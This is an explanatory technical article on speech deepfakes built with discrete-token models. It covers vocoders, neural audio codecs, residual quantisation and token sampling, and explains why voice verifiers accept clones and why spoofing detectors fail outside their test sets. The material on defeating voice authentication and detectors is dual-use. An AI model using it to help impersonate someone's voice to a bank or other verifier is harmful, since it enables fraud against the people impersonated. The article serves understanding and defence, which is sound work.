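# Speech deepfakes made with discrete-token models, and why they are hard to detect

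## Background: synthetic speech, voice authentication and error rates

A speech deepfake is synthetic speech meant to pass for a recording of a real person. Speech synthesis goes back more than five decades, and for much of that time it was used in applications such as navigation devices and call centres, with voices that few people would have taken for human (Sun, Yang and Lyu, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, 2026). *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes the newest methods as a continuation of this history, with the important difference that their output is now natural enough to sometimes deceive listeners.

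Many of the newest speech generators work with discrete tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a small piece of sound, and some can imitate a person from a few seconds of recorded speech. Two kinds of program are supposed to catch this synthetic speech. A speaker verification system checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A spoofing detector judges whether speech came from a living person or from a machine. Engineers trained many detectors on the output of the previous generation of synthesisers, so knowing how those synthesisers worked helps explain why token-based speech is hard to detect.

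### From sound to picture and back

Digital audio is stored as a waveform, a list of numbers that each give the air pressure at one instant. Speech generation now usually uses 24,000 of these samples per second, so a five-second sentence takes 120,000 numbers. Current models perform poorly on sequences of that length, so most synthesisers of the past decade worked with the mel spectrogram, a more compact representation of sound energy by time and frequency, with frequencies spaced roughly as the ear hears them.

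To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and applies a Fourier transform to each. For every frequency this gives a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where in its cycle the wave stands). The program throws the phases away, merges the magnitudes into bands that grow wider towards the high frequencies, and takes the logarithm. *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (2026) puts the whole procedure in one line:

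X = log(A · |S|)

Here S is the table of complex numbers that the Fourier transform produces, |S| holds their magnitudes, and A is a fixed matrix that does the merging.

Some real settings show how much goes missing. Yuan and Duan (2019), in *Spoofing Speaker Verification Systems with Deep Multi-Speaker Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, took 22,050 samples per second, in frames of 1,024 samples that started 256 samples apart, and used 80 mel bands. A frame of that size yields 513 magnitudes and 513 phases, and the mel spectrogram keeps 80 numbers. A second of speech shrinks from 22,050 samples to about 6,900 values. (Yuan and Duan thinned even that, keeping one frame in four.)

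The logarithm can be reversed, but the merging can't, because many different sets of 513 magnitudes give the same 80 band values. The phases are also lost. This hardly matters for a picture, since the ear is not sensitive to absolute phase in sustained sounds, according to *A sinusoidal signal reconstruction method for the inversion of the mel-spectrogram* (2022). But a loudspeaker needs a waveform, and to build one a program must pick a phase for every frequency in every frame. If it picks badly, the waves in overlapping frames fall out of step and partly cancel, which audibly degrades the sound.

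A vocoder (from "voice coder") is a program that turns a spectrogram or a similar description into an audible waveform. *iSTFTNet* (2022) divides this work into three steps: recovering the full set of magnitudes, reconstructing the phases, and converting frequencies back into a signal over time. Only the last step has an exact answer. For years engineers estimated the phases with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a signal-processing method. Then *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017) used WaveNet, a neural network that generates sound sample by sample, for the whole task. The quality was high, but WaveNet needed a lot of computation because it had to run once for every sample, or 22,050 times per second of audio in the example that *Expediting TTS Synthesis with Adversarial Vocoding* (2019) gives. Later vocoders need far less. *PhaseGAN* (2026), by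 Zhang et al., describes a current one that restores the magnitudes with one network, generates phases to fit them with another, and finishes with an inverse Fourier transform.

Part of any vocoder's output is guesswork, because the vocoder adds detail that is typical of its training data but absent from the input. King thinks that every waveform generator leaves tell-tale artefacts in the sound, audible or not, and that current detectors rely on them, perhaps too much.

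### The older synthesis chain

Older text-to-speech systems have three stages, ending with the vocoder. The first stage, called text analysis or the front-end, determines how the text should be read aloud. It expands "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine" and identifies whether "polish" means the nationality or the shoe cream. Many systems also spell out the pronunciation as a string of speech sounds. The acoustic model uses this output to predict a mel spectrogram, which sets how long each sound lasts, how the pitch moves and what the voice sounds like. The vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

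Acoustic modelling is the hardest step, because the same text can be spoken in many ways. King gives the example of "I like apples", which a person can say with the stress on any of the three words. A model trained to minimise its average error tends towards the average of all three readings, which no human speaker would produce. This averaging also flattens intonation and blurs the spectrum, making the speech sound muffled or buzzy. Generative models avoid this by sampling one reading at random from a learned distribution of likely ones. As a result, the same text comes out differently each time, occasionally with a mistake.

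In the older chain, a front-end error usually affects a word or two, but a vocoder's imperfections run through the entire recording, which makes them a convenient target for a detector.

A token model replaces the mel spectrogram with a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts them much as a text model predicts words. The decoder of a neural audio codec, a system trained to compress sound, replaces the vocoder and turns the tokens into a waveform.

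### Text-to-speech, voice conversion and speech editing

Text-to-speech generates speech from written text, while voice conversion takes a recording of one person and produces the same utterance in another person's voice. A typical converter extracts the words and pitch from the source recording, combines them with a numerical description of the target's voice, and generates new sound. It never fully separates the message from the speaker's identity, because pitch and timing carry both, so traces of the source speaker can remain in the output.

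Speech editing also starts from a recording but changes only part of it. The program replaces some words, fills a gap or continues the sentence. A detector may therefore have to classify a clip that is genuine except for a single word.

Cloning spans these categories, because the term covers any way of making a synthetic voice for a given person from a fairly small amount of that person's speech. King also observes that text-to-speech and voice conversion have been converging for years, and that some systems do both.

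### Speaker verification and the spoofing detector

Suppose a bank lets customers identify themselves by voice. A customer first enrols by recording one or more utterances. A neural network reduces the recording to a voice embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice largely independently of the words. When someone later rings up and claims to be that customer, the network computes a second embedding from the call, and the system measures how closely the two lists, u and v, agree. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

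similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they diverge. If it reaches the bank's preset threshold, the system accepts the caller.

Engineers train the network so that two clips of one speaker land close together and clips of different speakers land far apart. *SASV 2022* (Jung, Tak and colleagues, 2022), a report on a public contest in this field, used a popular network called ECAPA-TDNN, which was trained on more than 2,000 hours of celebrity interviews with 5,994 speakers and no synthetic speech. Such training does not teach the network to distinguish human speech from synthetic speech. A clone that reproduces a customer's voice lands close to the customer's own clips, so the system accepts it.

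Developers of cloning systems commonly measure their success by comparing the clone's embedding with that of real speech, using a network built for speaker verification. A clone that does well on this test is therefore more likely to pass a bank's voice check. It can do so without sounding good to a listener. King recounts that early statistical synthesisers, poor by modern standards, were very successful at fooling the verifiers of their day because both relied on similar statistical models.

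Engineers therefore place a spoofing detector, or countermeasure, beside the verifier. The detector separates bona fide speech, which a living person produced, from spoofed speech, which here means synthetic or converted speech presented in order to deceive. (The wider literature also counts replay, where an attacker plays back a real recording of the customer, as spoofing.) A thief who rings the bank and talks in their own voice is producing bona fide speech, so the verifier has to reject that call, not the detector.

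| Who or what is speaking | Speaker verification | Spoofing detector |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | should accept | should accept |
| Another person, in their own voice | should reject | should accept |
| A synthetic copy of the customer's voice | may well accept | must reject |

Yuan and Duan's experiment is an example of the last row. Their synthesiser was trained on about half an hour of speech from each target, and on average 54.69% of its fakes got past a verifier whose error rate on real voices averaged 1.75%. A separate spoofing detector had an error rate of 0.47% when tested against speech from the same synthesiser. Both the synthesiser and the defences are old now, but verifiers still check who is speaking, while separate detectors check whether the speech is fake.

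Usually the detector runs first, and only speech that it accepts reaches the verifier. Designers can also combine the two scores, but the result depends on how they are scaled. When Jung and colleagues added the detector's raw score to the verifier's similarity score, the error rate was 19.31%. It fell to 1.71% when they first rescaled the detector's score to between 0 and 1. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) instead uses the detector's score to adjust the voice embedding itself. With any of these methods, the detector can cause the system to reject honest callers whom the verifier would have accepted.

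### False acceptance, false rejection and the equal error rate

A verifier and a detector each produce a score and compare it with a threshold, so each can make two kinds of error. In a spoofing detector where a higher score means "more likely bona fide", a false acceptance is a fake clip that scores at or above the threshold, and a false rejection is a genuine clip that scores below it. The false acceptance rate is the share of all fake clips that are accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of all genuine clips that are rejected. For a verifier, false acceptances are other people or synthetic voices that it accepts as the customer.

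Imagine that a detector gives these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, to ten genuine clips and ten fakes:

- Genuine: 95, 91, 88, 84, 79, 73, 66, 58, 47, 32
- Fake: 71, 52, 44, 39, 35, 28, 21, 16, 9, 4

No threshold separates the groups perfectly. Moving it upwards exchanges one kind of mistake for the other:

| Threshold | Genuine clips rejected | False rejection rate | Fake clips accepted | False acceptance rate |
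|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 0% | 71, 52, 44, 39, 35 | 50% |
| 40 | 32 | 10% | 71, 52, 44 | 30% |
| 50 | 47, 32 | 20% | 71, 52 | 20% |
| 60 | 58, 47, 32 | 30% | 71 | 10% |
| 75 | 73, 66, 58, 47, 32 | 50% | none | 0% |

At a threshold of 50, both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. (A threshold of 48 or 52 would give the same result, because no clip scores between 47 and 52.) A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and tossing a coin gives 50%. Researchers like the EER because it lets them rank systems without deciding which kind of error is worse. A bank has to make that decision, and may well choose a different threshold from the table.

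An EER describes how one detector performs on one test set. In the contest that Jung and colleagues ran, the verifier's EER was 1.63% when all the impostors were people speaking in their own voices, and 23.83% when the test also included synthetic speech. Spoofing detectors are just as sensitive to the choice of clips. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested one well-known detector, unchanged, on three collections. The detector had been trained on data from the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, the main series of public contests for such detectors, and its EER on test data from that edition was 0.21%. Its EER was 7.92% on a sample from the 2021 edition and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection that includes deepfakes found in circulation.

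Even an EER measured on the right kind of speech can overstate how well a detector will perform in service, because finding the threshold where the error rates meet requires knowing which clips are fake. A detector in service has to use a threshold chosen in advance. If a poor telephone line lowered every score in the twenty-clip example by 30 points, the order of the clips would stay the same, so the EER would still be 20%, now at a threshold of 20. An operator who kept the threshold at 50 would reject six of the ten genuine clips and accept no fakes.

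Zhou and Wang prove that any change to the scores that preserves their order does not affect the EER. They also found that, with the threshold from the 2019 data, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. On the 2021 sample, it rejected 33.9% of the genuine speech.

The standard remedy is calibration, which rescales the scores so that a fixed threshold keeps its meaning. *WeDefense* (2026), a paper presenting a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, warns that calibration often fails when the speech in use differs from the training speech. Zhou and Wang's results support this. One method, re-fitting the scale on unlabelled clips, cut false rejections on In-the-Wild from 78.7% to 47.3%. On the 2021 sample, the same method made the detector accept every clip. The method assumes roughly equal amounts of genuine and fake speech, but 96%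 of that sample was fake.

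## Turning speech into discrete tokens

Engineers use ordinary recordings, without transcripts, to train a tokeniser, which converts speech into discrete tokens, together with a decoder, which turns the tokens back into audio. Most current tokenisers descend from the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) tested on images, video and speech.

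### The vector-quantised autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to copy their input through a bottleneck. The encoder shrinks a recording to a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder rebuilds the recording from them. A VQ-VAE adds a rounding step in the middle. It has a codebook of learned vectors e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, and replaces each encoder output z with the nearest of them:

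k = the index j for which |z − eⱼ| is smallest

The index k is the discrete token. The decoder has its own copy of the codebook, so it can look up each entry from its index alone, and the recording can be represented as a sequence of whole numbers.

Suppose the encoder outputs the vector (2.3, 1.1) and the codebook has four entries:

| Token | Codebook entry | Squared distance from (2.3, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
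| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.3² + 1.1² = 6.50 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.3² + 1.1² = 1.30 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2.3² + 0.9² = 6.10 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 0.3² + 0.9² = 0.90 |

The last entry is nearest, so the token is 3, and the decoder receives (2, 2) instead of (2.3, 1.1). A choice among four entries takes two bits. Real models do the same with longer vectors and bigger codebooks. Van den Oord and colleagues trained one speech model that had 512 codebook entries and produced one token for every 64 audio samples.

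### Training through the rounding step

Training adjusts both networks and the codebook to reduce a loss with three terms:

L = reconstruction error + |sg[z] − e|² + β · |z − sg[e]|²

Here e is the chosen codebook entry, and sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that the training program treats as fixed in that term. The reconstruction error measures how much the decoder's output differs from the original recording. The second term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the entry. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing while the entries lagged behind. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and got similar results with values from 0.1 to 2.0.

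In the example, the squared distance in both terms is 0.90. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook loss would shift entry 3 from (2, 2) to (2.06, 1.82). Many later systems drop the codebook loss and instead set each entry to a running average of the encoder outputs that round to it, much as k-means clustering does.

The reconstruction error is harder to use. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. But a slight change in z normally leaves the nearest entry the same, so the decoder's output doesn't change and the encoder has nothing to learn from.

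As a crude remedy, the training program computes the gradient at the decoder's input and copies it to the encoder's output, as if there had been no rounding. Suppose the decoder would do better if the second number in its input were smaller. The program applies that correction to the encoder, whose output for this sound might drop from (2.3, 1.1) to (2.3, 0.9). The nearest entry is now (2, 0), so the token changes from 3 to 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes these "straight-through" gradients as biased but effective.

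Van den Oord and colleagues also examined what the tokens captured. They trained a model on 109 speakers and gave its decoder a separate label for the speaker. The rebuilt speech had the same words as the original, but a quite different waveform and altered intonation. When they swapped the label, the same words came out in another person's voice. In a further test, they took a model trained without any text, with 128 entries and 25 tokens a second, and matched each token to the speech sound it most often accompanied. Guessing the sound this way was right 49.3% of the time, against 7.2% for always guessing the most common sound.

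### Codebook collapse

Training moves a codebook entry only when it is the nearest entry to some encoder output. An entry that starts far from all the outputs may never move, which leaves part of the codebook unused, a problem called codebook collapse. A codebook of 1,024 entries can carry 10 bits per token, but if the encoder uses only 64 of them, each token carries at most 6 bits, and a sequence of the same length describes the sound less well.

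The usual measure of collapse is entropy, the average information per token in bits:

H = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of all tokens that have the value k. H reaches 10 for a codebook of 1,024 entries when the encoder uses all of them equally often. Some researchers report the perplexity, 2 to the power H, which *Using Random Codebooks for Audio Neural AutoEncoders* (2024) uses to monitor each codebook. It can be read as the number of entries effectively in use.

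One remedy is to start the entries at the centres of clusters in real encoder outputs, and to replace any entry that falls out of use with a random recent output. Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023), in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, found that this still left codebooks underused. They instead projected each vector down to 8 numbers before searching for the nearest entry, and normalised its length so that only its direction counted. Their model then used 99% of the available bits, compared with 59% when the search was in 256 dimensions. *ERVQ* (2024) objects that the projection adds parameters to the model, but it seems to work. Gichamba and Busogi (2026), in *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs*, trained several models of this design, and each used at least 98.7% of its first codebook.

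### Neural audio codecs

Opus, the codec behind Zoom and Google Meet calls, compresses sound using signal-processing rules that engineers designed by hand. In a neural audio codec, the encoder, the quantiser (the rounding step) and the decoder are all learned. The three best-known neural codecs are SoundStream from Google, EnCodec from Meta and the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) from Kumar and colleagues. They date from 2021 to 2023, and *WaveRVQ* (2026) describes them as widely used in speech synthesis.

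All three take the raw waveform as input. The encoder in Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues' *SoundStream* (2021) passes it through four stages of learned filters, which shorten the sequence by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so every 320 samples become one vector, or frame. At 24,000 samples per second, that gives 75 frames per second, each covering about 13 milliseconds. The decoder performs the same stages in reverse.

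A learned encoder can keep whatever helps the decoder, including information about phase, which a mel spectrogram discards. Zeghidour and colleagues tested the benefit of a learned encoder by replacing theirs with a fixed mel filterbank and training the rest of the codec as before. The codec's score on ViSQOL, a program that estimates listeners' ratings on a five-point scale, fell from 3.96 to 3.33. With the learned encoder, the codec scored 3.76 even at half the bit rate.

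#### Residual vector quantisation

A single codebook isn't enough for good sound. At 6,000 bits per second and 75 frames per second, each frame gets 80 bits, and a codebook that used them all would need 2⁸⁰ entries, or about a million billion billion. Residual vector quantisation gets round this by rounding in layers. The first codebook approximates the vector, the second approximates the error that remains, and so on:

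r₁ = z

qᵢ = the entry of codebook i nearest to rᵢ

rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ − qᵢ

The decoder receives the sum q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ.

In the worked example, rounding (2.3, 1.1) to (2, 2) left an error of (0.3, −0.9). Suppose a second codebook has the entries (0, 1), (0, −1), (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), numbered from 0. The entry nearest the error is (0, −1), which is token 1. The frame becomes tokens 3 and 1, and the decoder receives (2, 2) + (0, −1) = (2, 1). The squared error falls from 0.90 to 0.10. Together, the two codebooks store eight vectors and can express sixteen combinations. SoundStream's eight codebooks of 1,024 entries store 8,192 vectors and can express 2⁸⁰ combinations.

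The number of layers has little effect on audio quality if the bits per frame stay the same. Zeghidour and colleagues compared 8 layers of 1,024 entries, 16 layers of 32 and 80 layers of 2, and the ViSQOL scores were 4.01, 3.98 and 3.92 respectively.

During training, SoundStream uses only the first n layers, with n chosen at random for each example. This lets one trained model work at several bit rates and pushes the most important information into the early layers. Kumar and colleagues observed that each further layer adds finer detail. Speech generators use this ordering by treating tokens from the early layers as "coarse" and tokens from the later layers as "fine".

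#### The arithmetic for EnCodec

The bit rate of such a codec follows from three numbers:

bits per second = frames per second × layers × log₂(entries per codebook)

In *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) gave EnCodec up to 32 layers of 1,024 entries each. With 8 layers, EnCodec turns 24 kHz audio into 75 × 8 = 600 tokens per second. Each token takes 10 bits, for a total of 6,000 bits per second. Uncompressed audio at 16 bits per sample takes 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second, or 64 times as much. A five-second sentence shrinks from 120,000 samples to 3,000 tokens.

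Défossez and colleagues had listeners rate clean speech on a scale that goes up to 100, with the original hidden among the versions:

| EnCodec layers | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Listeners' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 1,500 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 300 | 3,000 | 67.0 |
| 8 | 600 | 6,000 | 83.1 |
| 16 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 90.6 |
| (original recording) | – | 384,000 | 95.5 |

Opus scored 30.1 at 6,000 bits per second and 76.5 at 12,000. So EnCodec did better than Opus with half the bits, but it needed 16 layers to score within five points of the original.

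Défossez and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict each frame's tokens from earlier ones. Giving shorter codes to the more likely tokens cut the 6,000 bits to about 4,100 with no loss of quality. This works only because the tokens of real speech follow patterns, and a speech generator depends on the same patterns.

#### Adversarial training

If a codec learns only to minimise its average error, the result sounds bad for much the same reason as the averaged speech of older synthesisers. Codec developers therefore borrowed a technique from neural vocoders. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell decoded audio from original audio, and train the codec to defeat it. In SoundStream and EnCodec, the discriminator gives each clip a score D. Its own loss is

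max(0, 1 − D(original)) + max(0, 1 + D(decoded))

which pushes originals above 1 and decoded clips below −1. The codec has an extra term in its loss, max(0, 1 − D(decoded)), which falls as its output scores more like an original. A further term compares the two clips inside the discriminator, layer by layer. The contest can become lopsided: the EnCodec discriminator tended to overpower the decoder, so the training program skipped a third of its updates at 24 kHz.

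When Kumar and colleagues left out the discriminators, measures that compare spectrograms barely changed, but the audio buzzed because the decoder had not learned to reconstruct phase. The share of available bits in use also dropped from 99% to 62%.

A discriminator does roughly the same job during training as a spoofing detector does in use. Adversarial training therefore tends to remove the kinds of flaw that such a network can find, which is one reason to expect codec output to be hard to detect.

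### Semantic and acoustic tokens

Six hundred tokens per second is a lot for a language model, because ten seconds of speech would take 6,000 tokens and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Most of those tokens also describe fine acoustic detail, which makes it hard for the model to learn which words follow which.

Some speech tokens come from self-supervised speech models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled recordings. HuBERT and WavLM, for example, learned by predicting hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding audio. A program sorts the internal features of such a model into clusters and numbers the clusters, and these numbers serve as tokens. Researchers call them semantic tokens, although they reflect speech sounds more than meaning. Ordinary codecs produce acoustic tokens, which record the detail needed to rebuild the sound,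 including the speaker's voice and the room. *SpectroStream* (2025) notes that many speech generators combine the two kinds.

Some codecs produce both kinds of token. SpeechTokenizer trains its first layer to match HuBERT's features, so that this layer mostly carries the words and the later layers add the rest. Mimi, a codec from the French laboratory Kyutai, does something similar with WavLM. Kyutai made Mimi for its conversation system, Moshi. According to Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs*, others have since adopted the codec, including the voice company Sesame.

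According to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue systems, matching WavLM made Mimi's first layer much better at distinguishing speech sounds but could reduce the audio quality. Kyutai's explanation was that every later layer codes the error left by the first, so a first layer chosen for its phonetic content gives them a poor starting point. Mimi therefore has a split quantiser. One plain codebook holds the semantic token, a separate stack of seven residual layers processes the same encoder output in parallel, and the decoder receives the sum of the two outputs.

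Mimi produces only 12.5 frames per second, each covering 80 milliseconds. *Llama-Mimi* (2025) reports that each Mimi codebook has 2,048 entries, so each token takes 11 bits. With eight codebooks, Mimi produces 12.5 × 8 = 100 tokens per second, or 100 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second. This is less than a fifth of EnCodec's bitrate with eight layers.

The loss of fidelity from semantic guidance depends on the metric used. *Benchmarking Neural Speech Compression from a Rate-Distortion Perspective* (2026) compared SpeechTokenizer with FunCodec, a codec toolkit that does not emphasize semantic guidance. SpeechTokenizer needed about 509% more bits to reach the same ViSQOL score, but only 3.6% more to reach the same word error rate. The comparison used public releases of both, so part of the gap may come from training rather than design.

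### Fewer tokens per second

Another way to shorten the sequence is to use a single codebook instead of layers. BigCodec has one codebook of 8,192 entries, so each token takes 13 bits, and at 80 tokens per second its bit rate is 1,040 bits per second. WavTokenizer has one codebook of 4,096 entries and comes in versions that produce 75 or 40 tokens per second. A language model can process such a sequence like text, one token after another. BigCodec compensates for its coarse rounding with bigger networks, of more than 150 million parameters.

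Developers can also lower the frame rate and keep the layers. Gichamba and Busogi point out that Moshi and the speech generator Qwen3-TTS run their main network once per frame to predict the first token, and use a second network for the other layers. Speed then depends mostly on the number of frames. Ten seconds of speech takes 500 steps of the main network at 50 frames per second, and 125 at 12.5.

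Until recently, it seemed that the frame rate could not go much lower. Earlier researchers had found that quality collapsed at 6.25 frames per second, and suggested that each 160-millisecond frame contained too many speech sounds (an average of 2.6 in Gichamba and Busogi's data). Gichamba and Busogi reproduced the collapse with versions of DAC. A speech recogniser transcribed the rebuilt audio with a word error rate of 107.4%; the rate can exceed 100% because extra words also count as errors.

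But the cause was the training set-up. DAC trains on clips of 0.38 seconds, which contain only two frames at 6.25 frames per second, so the decoder was hardly trained to join frames together. When Gichamba and Busogi lengthened the clips so that each again held 19 frames, the word error rate dropped to 15.4%, with the same number of speech sounds per frame. They got partly intelligible speech even at 1.6 frames per second, though the recogniser's word error rate was then 63%.

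### What low bit rates lose

The bit rate, the length of the sequence and the fidelity of the sound constrain one another. Gichamba and Busogi ran eight published tokenisers on the same set of English audiobook recordings, which makes the trade-off easy to see. In their results, speaker similarity is the cosine similarity between voice embeddings of the original and the rebuilt speech, and naturalness is a program's estimate of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5:

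| Codec | Frames per second | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 24 kHz | 75 | 2,400 | 24,000 | 5.0% | 0.94 | 4.06 |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 50 | 600 | 6,000 | 5.3% | 0.90 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-TTS tokeniser | 12.5 | 200 | 2,200 | 5.4% | 0.91 | 4.13 |
| Mimi | 12.5 | 100 | 1,100 | 5.5% | 0.88 | 3.92 |
| BigCodec | 80 | 80 | 1,040 | 7.8% | 0.81 | 4.11 |
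| SNAC | 12, 23 and 47 | 82 | 984 | 13.1% | 0.59 | 3.02 |
| WavTokenizer | 75 | 75 | 900 | 11.4% | 0.66 | 3.79 |
| WavTokenizer | 40 | 40 | 480 | 24.4% | 0.52 | 3.57 |

(SNAC has three layers, which run at different frame rates.)

Mimi uses less than a twentieth of the bits of the 24 kHz version of DAC, yet the recogniser makes only slightly more errors on its speech. Below about 1,000 bits per second, both words and voices are preserved less well. Quality doesn't depend on bit rate alone, since Mimi and SNAC differ greatly despite having similar bit rates. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table is a better guide to which model performs best than to which design is best.

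Speech loses its resemblance to the speaker before it loses its naturalness. This is clearest in Gichamba and Busogi's own DAC models, which differ only in frame rate and the matching length of the training clips. As the frame rate fell from 50 to 12.5 frames per second, estimated naturalness stayed at about 4.0 while speaker similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.82. At 6.25 frames per second, naturalness was still 3.80, but similarity was down to 0.62. This is a serious limitation for a cloning system unless its decoder gets information about the target's voice from somewhere other than the tokens.

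Pétermann, Lim and colleagues (2026) explain in *HE-NAC* that codecs also often lose high frequencies when they shorten and round the signal, and that adversarially trained decoders fill in plausible but imprecise replacements. The researchers see this as a problem for high-fidelity music. It hardly matters for a speech deepfake, because the hiss of an "s" only has to sound right, not match the original.

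The Qwen3-TTS tokeniser reproduces the original waveform much less closely than Mimi does. It scored 0.65, against Mimi's 0.96, on a standard measure that compares the original and rebuilt signals piece by piece. Yet it had a lower word error rate and higher speaker similarity than Mimi, and the highest naturalness score in the table. Gichamba and Busogi attribute this to its design, which prioritises the words and the speaker's identity over the exact waveform.

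Codec rankings depend on the quality measure. In *GS-Codec* (2026), a new codec beat DAC on estimated naturalness and speaker similarity at about 6,000 bits per second, but DAC kept a small lead on PESQ, an older standard for judging speech quality. In *Evaluation of Audio Compression Codecs* (2025), DAC shrank files to one or two per cent of their original size but had worse perceptual quality than every traditional codec in the comparison. Those codecs compressed less, however, and neural codecs have the greatest advantage at low bitrates. In Zeghidour and colleagues' listening tests, traditional codecs needed 3.2 to 4 times as many bits to match SoundStream at 3,000 bits per second, but only 1.3 to 1.6 times as many at 12,000.

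Codecs in 2026 have mostly improved by getting the same quality from fewer bits. Listeners rated *PACodec* (2026) at 1,400 bits per second about as highly as earlier codecs at 2,000. Its developers had retrained those earlier codecs for the comparison. *VoCodec* (2026) uses fewer bits for unvoiced sounds such as "s" and "f", where the vocal cords don't vibrate, with no noticeable loss of quality for listeners. At 1,100 bits per second, it matched other codecs at 1,500. *An Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Speech Codec with Plain-to-Pseudo Synergistic Vector Quantization* (2026) describes a single-codebook codec that works at 500 bits per second. Its quality is comparable to BigCodec's at the same rate, and it needs about 5% of the computation.

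Even at higher bit rates, a decoder rebuilds sound from rounded numbers, which usually leaves some trace. In *HCFD*, Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026) passed recordings of patients through seven neural codecs. They say the output keeps most of the content and the speaker's traits but has subtle artefacts from the rounding and the limited bandwidth.

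## Sampling new speech: a spoken-digit model worked through

A tokeniser and its decoder can only rebuild recordings that already exist. To produce new speech, a program needs a new token sequence that resembles those of real speech. Picking tokens at random doesn't work, because nearly all sequences decode to noise. A second model is therefore trained on the tokens of real recordings to learn which sequences are likely.

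*VQalAttent* (Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2024) presents a very simple system of this kind, which generates single spoken digits. This small teaching model can't clone anyone's voice, but it has the same main parts as much larger systems, and they are easy to examine separately.

### Predicting the next token

With 256 possible tokens, a sequence of 352 tokens can take 256³⁵² forms, so no model could store a probability for each. But the probability of a whole sequence always equals a product of simpler ones:

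p(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) = p(c₁) · p(c₂ | c₁) · p(c₃ | c₁, c₂) · … · p(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

Here c₁ is the first token, and p(c₂ | c₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. This factorisation is exact, so a model only has to estimate the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. Models that generate this way are called autoregressive.

VQalAttent uses a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind GPT and similar text models. The network turns each token into a vector, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of 12 blocks. In each block, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted average of information from its own position and earlier ones. The weights depend on the vectors, so the network can learn how much each earlier token matters for a prediction. A mask sets the weights of all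 later positions to zero so that the network can't use the token it is supposed to predict.

At each position the network finally produces a score s for every codebook entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

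L = −Σ ln p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Suppose a codebook has three entries, and a real recording has the tokens 0, 2, 2. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.5, the second 0.6 and the third 0.8. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. The loss is 0.69 + 0.51 + 0.22 = 1.43 (after rounding), which is −ln 0.24. So lowering the loss is the same as making the real recording more probable. As a baseline, a model that gave each entry a probability of one third would have a loss of 3.30.

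Unlike the rounding step in the tokeniser, this loss has a simple gradient. The gradient for each score is the probability the model gave that entry, minus 1 if the entry was correct. Suppose that at the second token the model gave entries 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the correct entry was 2. The gradients are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4, so a training step lowers the first two scores and raises the third. The correction is smaller when the model already gave the correct entry a higher probability.

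The mask lets the network predict the token at every position of a recording in one pass, using the real earlier tokens. Generation is slower because the network has to run once for each new token. Each prediction also depends on tokens the network itself has produced, so one odd choice can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data and make the next predictions less reliable.

### Sampling with temperature

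The trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate sampling step chooses the token. Always taking the most probable token would give the same sequence every time. Most systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, and many first divide the scores by a number T, called the temperature:

p(k) = exp(sₖ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

If the scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

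| Temperature | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

To draw a token, the program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, picks a random number in that range, and selects the token whose interval contains it. At a temperature of 1, token 0 covers 0 to 0.665 and token 1 covers 0.665 to 0.910, so a random number of 0.70 selects token 1. At a temperature of 0.5, token 0 covers 0 to 0.867, so the same random number selects token 0. The program appends the selected token to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the sequence is complete.

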